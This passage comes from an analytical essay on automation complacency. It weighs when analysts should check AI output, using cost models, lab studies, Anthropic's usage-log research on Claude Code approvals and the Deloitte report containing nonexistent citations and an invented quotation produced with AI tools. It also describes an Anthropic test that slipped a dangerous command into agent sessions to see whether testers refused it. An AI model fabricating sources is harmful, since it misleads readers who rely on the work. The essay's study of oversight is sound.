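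In one reply, Duley and colleagues (1997) superimposed the gauges on the joystick task, so that participants had them in view while they steered. Participants still missed failures. Merritt and colleagues conclude from this and similar attempts that complacency depends on where people direct their attention as well as where they look.

This rules out the simplest excuse, that people missed the failures because they were looking at another part of the screen. But it only partly answers Moray and Inagaki, because attention is limited even when everything is in view, so a person may do best by concentrating on the moving target and ignoring the gauges behind it. Eye-tracking studies have the same limitation. Merritt and colleagues report that people who missed failures had looked at the automated task less than those who caught them, which shows how they missed the failures but not whether they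 should have looked more.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) answered the objection more directly by counting checks. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, 24 people ran a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew which readings a person would have to look at to verify each diagnosis, and they recorded which ones participants looked at. Participants checked less than verification required. Those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to be the ones who had checked least. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked more, though still not everything.

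This method avoids a circular argument that Merritt and colleagues criticize, in which researchers infer complacency from a missed failure and then use complacency to explain the miss. Bahner and colleagues could identify someone who checked too little even if the aid happened to be right. But their standard was a full check, which isn't always worth the effort. By that standard, an analyst who only reconciles the total and counts the rows would look complacent even when those are the only checks worth running.

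*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* comes closest to the comparison that Moray and Inagaki asked for. It calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, assigns a penalty to departures from it, and applies the model to data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation incurred larger penalties for how they monitored. In the model, the best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was.

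That last result is surprising, because the break-even rule implies that a more reliable system needs less checking. Any verdict of this kind depends on how researchers weigh the effort of looking against the harm of missing a failure, and the same behavior could be optimal with different weights.

Together, the experiments show that busy people miss many failures they could have caught. They are weaker evidence that people would have done better overall by checking more. For data analysis, the most useful approach is to keep Bahner and colleagues' method but judge the checks someone ran against the checks that were worth running.

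### Judging the decision by what she knew

One way to judge the analyst is by whether the chart turned out to be right. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance. Accepting an AI system's recommendation counts as appropriate if the recommendation was correct and inappropriate if it was wrong. Most research on overreliance uses some version of this standard.

They object first that nobody can apply this standard until the result is known, and that a good decision may then count as inappropriate. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to go badly. Their second objection is that identical decisions can be classified differently. Two people with the same details apply for a loan, and the AI system makes the same prediction for both. One repays and the other defaults, so by this standard accepting the prediction was appropriate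 in one case and inappropriate in the other, although the lender had no way to tell the applicants apart.

Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which counts relying on the AI system as appropriate if it could be expected to do better than the person. In their example, a person is right 60 percent of the time and the AI system 99.999 percent. A person who is unsure and accepts the AI system's answer has made the right decision, even if that answer turns out to be wrong.

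This standard has to include the analyst's time. If only accuracy mattered, she should do the revenue analysis by hand, but when her hours count too, using the AI system and checking its work for 20 minutes is the better choice. Skipping a check was therefore sensible if, given what she knew or could easily have found out, the check would have taken more time than it could be expected to save. Whether the chart turned out to be right does not change that judgment.

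Outcomes are also weak evidence of how carefully an analyst checks. Suppose that an analyst either runs the 20-minute check, which lets 5 percent of analyses go out wrong, or only glances at the charts, which lets 9 percent go out wrong, and that her manager thinks the two are equally likely. If one of her analyses is wrong, the chance that she only glances rises from 50 to 64 percent. If ten in a row are right, it falls to 39 percent.

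Fok and Weld point out that a team's performance may suffer if people misjudge how accurate they are compared with the AI system. They list several kinds of information that could help people make this judgment. The crudest is the system's average accuracy. People can also use the details of the case, as photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure for snowy landscapes because it tends to get them wrong. They can also use the answer itself. If a system rarely gives false positives, for example, they can accept its positive findings and check only its negative ones. An analyst who makes these distinctions will check some analyses much more than others, and a manager can look for that variation.

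### What to ask about a skipped check

**Does she check more when more is at stake?** The formula for the best checking time adds 20 minutes for each doubling of the avoidable loss, so she should check for about 70 minutes longer if an error would waste 400 hours instead of 40. Someone who gives every analysis the same two minutes is probably following a habit. The exception is very low-stakes work, where even twice the loss may be too small to justify a check.

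**Does she check more when the data is unfamiliar?** Her record on familiar data counts for less on a new database, so she should check more until she has a record there too. If she checks a first analysis of another company's accounts no more than she checks her own quarterly report, she is relying on evidence from her own reports.

**Does she check more after finding an error?** How much more she should check depends on her record. The table uses Laplace's rule and the formula for the best checking time, assuming that her past checks were full checks of randomly chosen analyses.

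| Record so far | Estimated error rate | After one more check, which finds an error | Extra checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 checks, no errors | 4.5% | 8.7% | 19 minutes |
| 50 checks, no errors | 1.9% | 3.8% | 19 minutes |
| 20 checks, 2 errors | 13.6% | 17.4% | 7 minutes |
| 100 checks, 10 errors | 10.8% | 11.7% | 2 minutes |

The first error in a clean record nearly doubles the estimated error rate, so she should check noticeably more after it. An eleventh error barely changes the estimate, so she can reasonably carry on as before. The extra checking should last until new evidence brings the estimate down. If she checks everything for two days and then returns to her old routine, she was probably reacting to the embarrassment.

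**Can she state the error rate she is relying on?** A rough figure is enough if she can say where it came from, such as "two errors in the 40 I redid last quarter." "It's never been wrong" is a poor answer unless she has been checking. Some experienced people judge well without a number, so failing this test alone is weak evidence of complacency. Asking how much she trusts the tool is less useful. Merritt and colleagues tested two new attitude scales on 475 people online, one about using automation to reduce workload and one about monitoring it. Only the monitoring scale predicted how often people said they would monitor automation in imagined situations, and that result only links one set of survey answers to another.

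**Did she decide to skip the check, or did it never occur to her?** If she decided, she can usually name the check, roughly how long it would have taken, and what she did with the time. Moray and Inagaki's defense depends on how she used that time. Skipping a three-minute reconciliation can be sensible if she does it to finish the recommendation, but it is hard to justify if she does it to spend half an hour on the chart's colors.

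The manager should ask why a check was skipped before anyone knows whether the analysis was right, because people can easily invent a reason afterward. A one-line note written when the analysis goes out is better evidence than memory. It might read "Reconciled to ledger, counted rows, did not recompute regions because of the deadline." The next reader can also see from the note what nobody has checked.

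### Three analysts who skipped a check

A retail analyst sends out a weekly sales report without checking it, and one week it is wrong. She had fully checked 60 randomly chosen reports and found one error, so she estimated the error rate at 3.2 percent. Fixing a wrong report later takes five hours longer than fixing it at once. Reconciling the total takes three minutes and would catch a quarter of errors, so it would have saved 2.4 minutes on average. A 20-minute check that catches half of them would have saved 4.8 minutes. Each check would have taken longer than it saved, so she was right to skip both, even though this report was wrong. If she found the error through another of her random checks, her estimate rises to 4.8 percent. Reconciling now saves 3.6 minutes on average, so she should start doing it, but she should still skip the longer check.

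A consultant uses an AI system to estimate revenue per customer for a company that his client wants to buy. He has never used the company's database before. He looks at the chart for a minute, as he does with every chart, and sends it. The figure is right. A wrong one would have wasted 400 hours of work, and even if the check would have caught an error in only 2.5 percent of analyses, as on the familiar data in the earlier example, three minutes with the ledger would have saved almost ten hours on average. When his manager asks why he left it out, he says that he hadn't thought of it and that the system has always been fine. This is complacency with a lucky result. (The working definition wouldn't count it, because nothing went wrong, but a manager shouldn't have to wait for a failure before changing such a habit.)

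The hardest of the three to judge is a hospital planner who uses AI-generated forecasts of how many beds each ward will need. She spends an hour checking the forecast for intensive care and five minutes checking the one for a small clinic. She can explain every check she skips, and she says the system is wrong about 2 percent of the time. But she bases that figure on two complaints about the last 100 forecasts. She has hardly looked for errors that nobody complained about, so the true rate could be several times higher.

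Her reasoning is sound, but she is relying on a bad estimate of the error rate. If the true rate is 10 percent, she checks less than a well-informed observer would, and patients may suffer as much as if she had been inattentive. Telling her to be more careful won't help much, because by her own estimate she is already careful enough. Fully checking 20 or 30 random forecasts would help more, because it would give her a better estimate.

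### What usage records show

A company with hundreds of analysts can't question each of them, so it may look at software logs instead. Anthropic has published several studies of such logs, mostly about Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. In the period these studies cover, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. This rise is not necessarily a sign of complacency, because experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts until it stops) compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic suggests that users start by approving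 each step in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt, and with experience switch to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but the same numbers could come from people who have stopped paying attention. If nobody reviews the steps in advance, more of them will go visibly wrong, and even an inattentive user will interrupt an agent that is obviously making mistakes. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says of the same increase that experienced users don't intervene much more often, and they do leave about 91 percent of turns uninterrupted.

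Many of the interruptions also had little to do with catching mistakes. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons, only 32 percent were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17 percent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A silent error gives the user no reason to interrupt, so a user could interrupt often and still miss most of the errors that matter in data analysis.

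The comparison also involves different kinds of people. It covers users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and appeared in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred to give the agent more freedom from the start.

Another Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions and gives more support to the idea that people learn when to delegate. When users showed expertise in the task, each instruction led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for novices. Among novices, 15 percent of sessions ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. If people delegated more out of carelessness, one would expect their sessions to succeed less often.

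However, Claude rated the users' expertise from the transcripts, partly by what they asked it to verify and whether they corrected it. The study may therefore have labelled people as experts because they checked well. The study also measured success from the transcripts, using evidence such as passing tests and users saying they were satisfied, so an analysis with a silent error could easily count as a success.

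People may check some things closely and others hardly at all. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of the agent's requests to take a single action but rejected 39 percent of its plans. This could be a sensible use of attention, since reviewing a plan covers many actions at once and most single actions are harmless. It could also mean that people approve single actions without reading them, which is how Anthropic interprets much of it.

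To find out, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Some of that decline could be learning from the agent's record, because Laplace's rule puts the chance of a dangerous request at about 2 percent after 50 harmless ones in a row. But reading a command takes only seconds, and the low refusal rate early in a session shows that most testers missed the danger before they had much of a record to rely on.

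Of all these results, this one comes closest to showing complacency, but the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. They knew someone was evaluating them but not for what, so they may have thought finishing the coding task mattered most. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing these requests with an automated check.

People also seem to question work less when it looks finished. The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Claude, of which 1,209 produced something such as code, a document or an interactive tool. In those 1,209 conversations, users gave more detailed instructions and were, for instance, 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

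Anthropic suggests that polished work may discourage questions, but also points out that accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a screen layout, and that people may test the result outside the chat. An analyst who compares a chart with the ledger leaves no trace in the conversation, so she looks the same there as one who checks nothing. Users who have learned to give better instructions may also have less to question afterward.

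To tell whether analysts have learned when to check or have become complacent, a company would need to record what was at stake in each analysis and which checks people ran outside the chat, then fully redo a random sample of the analyses. Analysts who have learned when to check will do less on routine work but still check important or unfamiliar analyses, and the sample should contain few serious errors that a quick check would have caught. Complacent analysts will check less on everything, including work that warranted a few more minutes of checking.

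## When someone else pays for the missed error

An analyst can weigh every check sensibly and still check too little if most of the harm from an error falls on other people. The revenue example has so far treated all 40 hours wasted by a wrong answer as the analyst's own. In practice, the sales managers who have to move the budget back would lose most of those hours.

### Two of the 40 hours

Suppose the analyst loses only 2 of the 40 hours. If she skips the 20-minute check, she loses an average of 0.2 hours, which is 10 percent of 2 hours. If she runs it, she spends 0.33 hours checking and an average of 0.2 hours on rework, and loses an average of 0.1 hours to the errors she misses.

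| Expected cost in hours | To the analyst | To everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.20 | 4.00 |
| 20-minute check | 0.63 | 2.53 |

If she skips the check, she saves 26 minutes and her colleagues lose almost two hours. Even if the check took no time, she would be better off skipping it, because finding an error means four hours of rework for her and saves her only two.

The check pays for her only if her share of the loss is greater than

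(time to redo + time to check / share of analyses in which it catches an error) / total loss

which is (4 + 0.33 / 0.05) / 40, or about 27 percent. She would have to bear nearly 11 of the 40 hours. Cheaper checks need a smaller share. Reconciling the total with the ledger takes three minutes and catches an error in 2.5 percent of analyses, so it pays for her if she bears 15 percent.

A manager who asked her the questions in the previous section might find nothing wrong. She knows the error rate, can name the check she skipped and made good use of the time she saved. The manager would also have to ask whose hours she counted when she decided to skip the check. She may not be selfish, since people often don't know how much work their mistakes cause after they hand something over.

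### When a better AI system makes the employer worse off

In the model by Huang and colleagues described earlier, the worker decides whether to delegate a task and how hard to check it, but the outcome also affects the employer. They define a worker's quality as the value of her choices to the employer. If she and the employer weighed success, failure and effort identically, access to AI could never reduce her quality, because she would use it only when doing so left both at least as well off.

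An employer usually gives success more weight, relative to the worker's effort, than the worker does. Huang and colleagues prove that when this is true, and better checkers catch more errors, there is a threshold of checking ability among workers who delegate. Quality rises for workers above the threshold and falls for those below it. The result holds even if nobody overrates the AI system or makes any other mistake.

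In the default example, succeeding instead of failing is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the employer, who counts her effort at only 30 percent. The worker with an efficiency of 0.71 gains 0.05 by delegating without checking, but the employer loses 2.6 because she succeeds less often and gains only about 0.4 from her saved effort. Her quality falls from 7.1 to 4.9, below the example's standard of 6.4 for a qualified worker.

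Getting better at checking can also reduce quality. By the paper's formulas, the worker with an efficiency of 0.8 switches from working by hand to delegating once she becomes just good enough at checking. Her success rate then drops from 75 to about 74 percent. The effort she saves makes up for that drop for her, but her employer is slightly worse off.

A more reliable AI system can raise quality for some workers and lower it for others. Among workers who can't check its output at all, if the system succeeds 65 percent of the time, those with an efficiency below 0.72 delegate and produce lower quality than they would by hand. If it succeeds 68 percent of the time, workers with efficiencies up to 0.80 delegate, and all of them still produce lower quality than they would by hand. Those who were already delegating do better than before, but the new delegators, who used to do the task well themselves,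 do worse.

With the same formulas, the range of workers for whom quality falls stops widening and starts to shrink once the AI system succeeds about 69 percent of the time. It disappears at 75 percent, when the system is as good as the workers. The widening matters most for tasks on which AI is still somewhat worse than the people who use it. Huang and colleagues show the widening only for their chosen numbers and don't claim it as a general theorem. Their model covers one worker doing one task, so it leaves out colleagues who might catch the error.

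### Evidence that the work moves to other people

In a survey that KPMG ran with the University of Melbourne, 66 percent of employees who use AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it (*Trust, attitudes and use of AI*, 2025). The survey covered 32,352 workers in 47 countries, according to its leaders, Lockey and Gillespie, in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* (2025).

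The 66 percent includes anyone who had ever done this. Twenty-four percent said they did it rarely, and 42 percent said sometimes or more often. The rate was 57 percent in Australia (KPMG, 2025) and 51 percent in New Zealand, according to a separate KPMG (2025) summary. The fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, so the answers reflect the use of older AI systems and perhaps older habits.

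KPMG calls this "complacent use", but the survey question doesn't distinguish complacency from good judgment. Someone who accepted an AI-written lunch invitation would give the same answer as someone who accepted a revenue forecast. In the survey, 56 percent said they had made mistakes because of AI, which suggests that unchecked work causes trouble, but the survey doesn't show who had to fix those mistakes.

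A second survey measured how many workers receive "workslop", AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. BetterUp, which sells workplace training and coaching, ran the survey online with the Stanford Social Media Lab in September 2025. *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports that 40 percent of 1,150 full-time US desk workers had received some in the past month. Just under half of the workslop passed between colleagues at the same level, according to Fortune (2025), while 18 percent of respondents had received it from people who reported to them and 16 percent from people above them.

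Each incident took recipients almost two hours, which BetterUp says is about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work without AI. If so, the shortcut wasted time overall, even before counting the time the sender spent. But recipients were estimating both their own time and the sender's, and the earlier evidence on recalled hours gives little reason to trust a 20-minute difference.

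The survey's headline figure is $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 employees, based on $186 a month. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* applies the $186 only to affected employees, so the average across all employees is about $75 a month. The survey also has no comparison with the period before AI, when people sent each other poor work too. BetterUp benefits from a large number, because the same page advertises its product as a way to turn AI investments into "real performance gains".

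Senders also face some of the consequences. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* (2026) reports that 42 percent of recipients saw the sender as less trustworthy afterward, and a third were less willing to work with that person again. A damaged reputation might matter far more to the analyst than the 2 hours in the example, but the risk of one discourages only the errors that recipients notice. A colleague will resent an empty slide deck but may never find out that a revenue figure counted some orders twice.

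*AI Debt* (2026), a conceptual paper, compares the general pattern to technical debt, the future work that programmers create when they take shortcuts. People who produce AI-generated work faster than they validate it build up an obligation to fix it later, which often falls on someone else. This debt has a principal and an interest rate. In the revenue example, the principal might be the four hours needed to redo a wrong analysis, and the interest might be the additional hours lost once managers have moved money because of it.

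The debt analogy helps explain why an early check takes less work than a late one, but it can also mislead. A borrower certainly owes money, whereas 90 percent of the unchecked analyses in the example are right and need no repair. Skipping a check is more like leaving other people's property uninsured. The paper proposes a way to organize evidence from law, education, publishing and office work, but it doesn't measure how much debt anyone has accumulated.

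Companies can face the same temptation as the analyst. According to MIT Sloan, Catalini and other researchers argue that competition pushes some companies to deploy AI systems before people have fully checked them, because production is fast and cheap while verification is slow. A company that waits may lose customers immediately, but if it deploys an unchecked system that fails, the public bears part of the harm.

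### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte's 237-page report cited books and papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, alerted the media after noticing that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field.

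Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that its officials learned of the problem from a journalist on August 22, 2025. The journalist listed two nonexistent books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a nonexistent article attributed to Carolyn Adams, and a real article by Terry Carney cited under the wrong title. The journalist also said that Carney's article argued against something close to the claim Deloitte had cited it to support.

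Deloitte wrote in a letter published by the Department of Finance (2025) that the employment department had agreed to the use of ChatGPT for analyzing the computer system's code. But at the end of the project, Deloitte's team also used AI tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. The letter said that staff had reviewed the output and corrected some of the errors, but not all. Six weeks later, Deloitte's chief executive apologized to the employment department in a second letter, which said that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both accounts can be true if staff checked the output, but less fully than the firm's own rules required.

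Deloitte repaid A$97,587 of a A$440,000 contract, or about 22 percent, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a party press release about a Senate hearing. The refund didn't cover the time that Rudge, the journalist and the officials spent on the errors. Deloitte also had other costs, including a review of the whole report under its chief risk officer. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that by December the government was reviewing Deloitte's place on a list of approved suppliers.

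Deloitte probably had more to lose in future work. *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), a Department of Finance brief, lists large consultancy contracts active in the second half of 2025. At least four were Deloitte's, worth about A$27 million in total.

The missed citation errors are therefore hard to defend as the result of a sensible bet, even counting only Deloitte's own losses. Suppose looking up every reference would have cost A$5,000 in staff time. The refund alone would have justified that expense if the checks reduced the chance of having to pay one by more than about 5 percentage points. It is unclear whether the individuals who formatted the citations had as much reason to check them, because nobody has published what they stood to lose.

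Deloitte said the corrections didn't affect its findings, and the employment department stood by those findings. The known errors were in the citations and the case summary, not in the analysis of the code. An outsider could find them because anyone can check whether a book exists. Rudge couldn't have found a faulty join in a private database, so a client who relies on outsiders to notice errors will hear about invented books much sooner than about wrong numbers.

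### Giving the analyst a reason to check

**Sharing the loss.** The company could make the analyst responsible for enough of the repair work that checking is worth her time. She would need to bear 27 percent of the loss if people traced every error to her, or 53 percent if they traced only half. She would also be punished for bad luck, because the 20-minute check misses half of the errors even when she runs it properly. A penalty above the equivalent of about 83 hours per error would lead her to run full checks on analyses that don't need them.

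It is easier for her manager to give her extra time for rework, so that the four hours no longer count against her when she finds an error. The check is then worthwhile for her once she bears 17 percent of the loss, instead of 27 percent.

Rewards for success, like penalties for failure, mostly go to people whose behavior doesn't change. Huang and colleagues consider an employer who gives the worker 1 of its 14 units of benefit from each success. By their formulas, among workers who can't check, this lowers the threshold for unchecked delegation only from 0.72 to 0.70. The employer gains from the few who return to working by hand but rewards all the others for successes it would have had anyway.

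A company can reward visible checking. In the revenue example, the analyst would run the 20-minute check if she received credit worth 26 minutes. The check saves everyone combined almost an hour and a half, so the company would still benefit after giving her that credit. Huang and colleagues find that such rewards lead more workers to check. With the reward they test, a worker with an efficiency of 0.5 starts checking at an ability of 0.14 instead of 0.18.

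Their employer can see how much effort a worker makes, but a real manager may see only a ticked box. An analyst who ticks it after a one-minute glance earns the same 26 minutes and avoids any rework. The company could instead reward her for each error she finds. She finds one in 5 percent of analyses, so a reward worth about 8.7 hours per error would give her the same incentive, and she would get nothing for just ticking the box. But she might report trivial errors, and somebody would have to decide which ones count.

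In an essay on the University of Hong Kong's website, Fahn and Li argue that skipping checks is rational when employers reward visible output, because AI makes output easy to produce while checking remains slow and mostly invisible. They want companies to promote people for catching subtle errors or challenging plausible but wrong conclusions. They also warn against leaving the checking to automatic tools, citing evidence that people examine work less carefully once an algorithm has checked it.

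**Random re-checking.** A company can re-examine a random share of analyses and penalize people who skipped a required check. Skipping saves the analyst 0.43 hours, so the share needed to deter her is

time saved by skipping / penalty if caught

If the penalty equals eight hours of work, re-examining 5.4 percent of analyses is enough to deter her from skipping the check. On a day when her time is worth twice as much, skipping saves her the equivalent of 0.97 hours, and the required share rises to about 12 percent. A rate that is high enough in a quiet week may therefore be too low before a deadline.

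This works only if the re-checker looks at whether she ran the check. If the company penalizes her only for errors, skipping the check raises her chance of a penalty from 5 to 10 percent for each analysis it re-examines. If the penalty is eight hours, her expected penalty then rises by only 0.4 hours even when the company re-examines everything, which isn't quite enough to deter her. With a 40-hour penalty, the company would have to re-examine about 22 percent of analyses to deter her.

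Looking at an analyst's saved reconciliation and row counts might take ten minutes, compared with four hours for redoing the analysis. Some re-checks should still redo the whole analysis, because these full re-checks also provide the random sample needed to estimate the error rate. The re-checkers need a reason not to skip their own work, and the analysts have to believe the re-checks happen.

The same Australian Department of Finance brief describes a large penalty in a case that didn't involve AI. The department suspended the research firm McNair yellowSquares from a supplier panel in August 2024 over incidents that an independent report blamed on one employee. It reinstated the firm a year later, after McNair had introduced measures such as GPS tracking of devices and spot checks by supervisors. The brief gives no figures on whether the spot checks have caught or deterred anything.

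Having one named person sign off works better than dividing responsibility. Suppose the analyst and her manager each bear 15 percent of the loss from a missed error. Neither will run the check, because it is worthwhile only for someone who bears at least 27 percent. If one of them bears the full 30 percent, that person will run it.

The person who signs the report also needs the time and knowledge to check it. A busy manager who signs 40 reports a week will probably rely on the analyst, and the analyst may check less because she knows the manager has to approve the report. The signature then makes readers more confident in the report, even though neither person has checked it enough to justify that confidence.

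A note disclosing which checks were made, such as "Totals match the ledger, definition of customer not confirmed", takes a minute to write and lets whoever can most easily check the rest do so. The head of finance may know the definition and spot the error at once, just as Rudge recognized the nonexistent book. The note also makes random re-checking quicker, because the re-checker knows what evidence to ask for.

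Telling readers only that AI was involved is less helpful. Deloitte's revised report discloses the AI tool used on the computer code, but knowing the tool doesn't tell a reader which results someone has checked. Lockey and Gillespie recommend that, when the stakes are high, employees disclose how they used AI and what they checked. They also cite research showing that people trust colleagues less for admitting they used AI. In their survey, 61 percent of employees had avoided revealing their use of it. If only the honest analysts write notes, they may look less competent than colleagues who did the same work and kept quiet, so the company should require a note from everyone.

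### When requiring more checks wastes time

A manager who has just dealt with an expensive error may want to require a full check of everything. The Next Web points out that adding a layer of human checking uses up the time AI was supposed to save. In the revenue example, requiring full checks would be slightly worse for everyone combined than no checks, and if the AI system is wrong only 1 percent of the time, it would waste about nine times as many hours.

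Such a rule is also harder to enforce. A full check leaves the analyst 3.7 hours worse off than skipping it, so with the same eight-hour penalty the company would have to re-examine 46 percent of analyses to deter her from skipping it, compared with 5.4 percent for the 20-minute check. Without that much supervision, she is likely to tick the box without checking, and readers will believe that someone has checked everything. Fahn and Li worry that companies that can't solve the problem of checking will standardize work until it is easy to audit, leaving people with narrower jobs and less room for judgment.

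Sometimes the company should also leave a check to the person who receives the analysis. If the analyst needs half an hour to confirm the definition of a customer and the head of finance needs one minute, leaving it to the head of finance saves time, as long as they know about it. The company should require the checks that would be worth doing if the person checking also bore the whole loss from a missed error.
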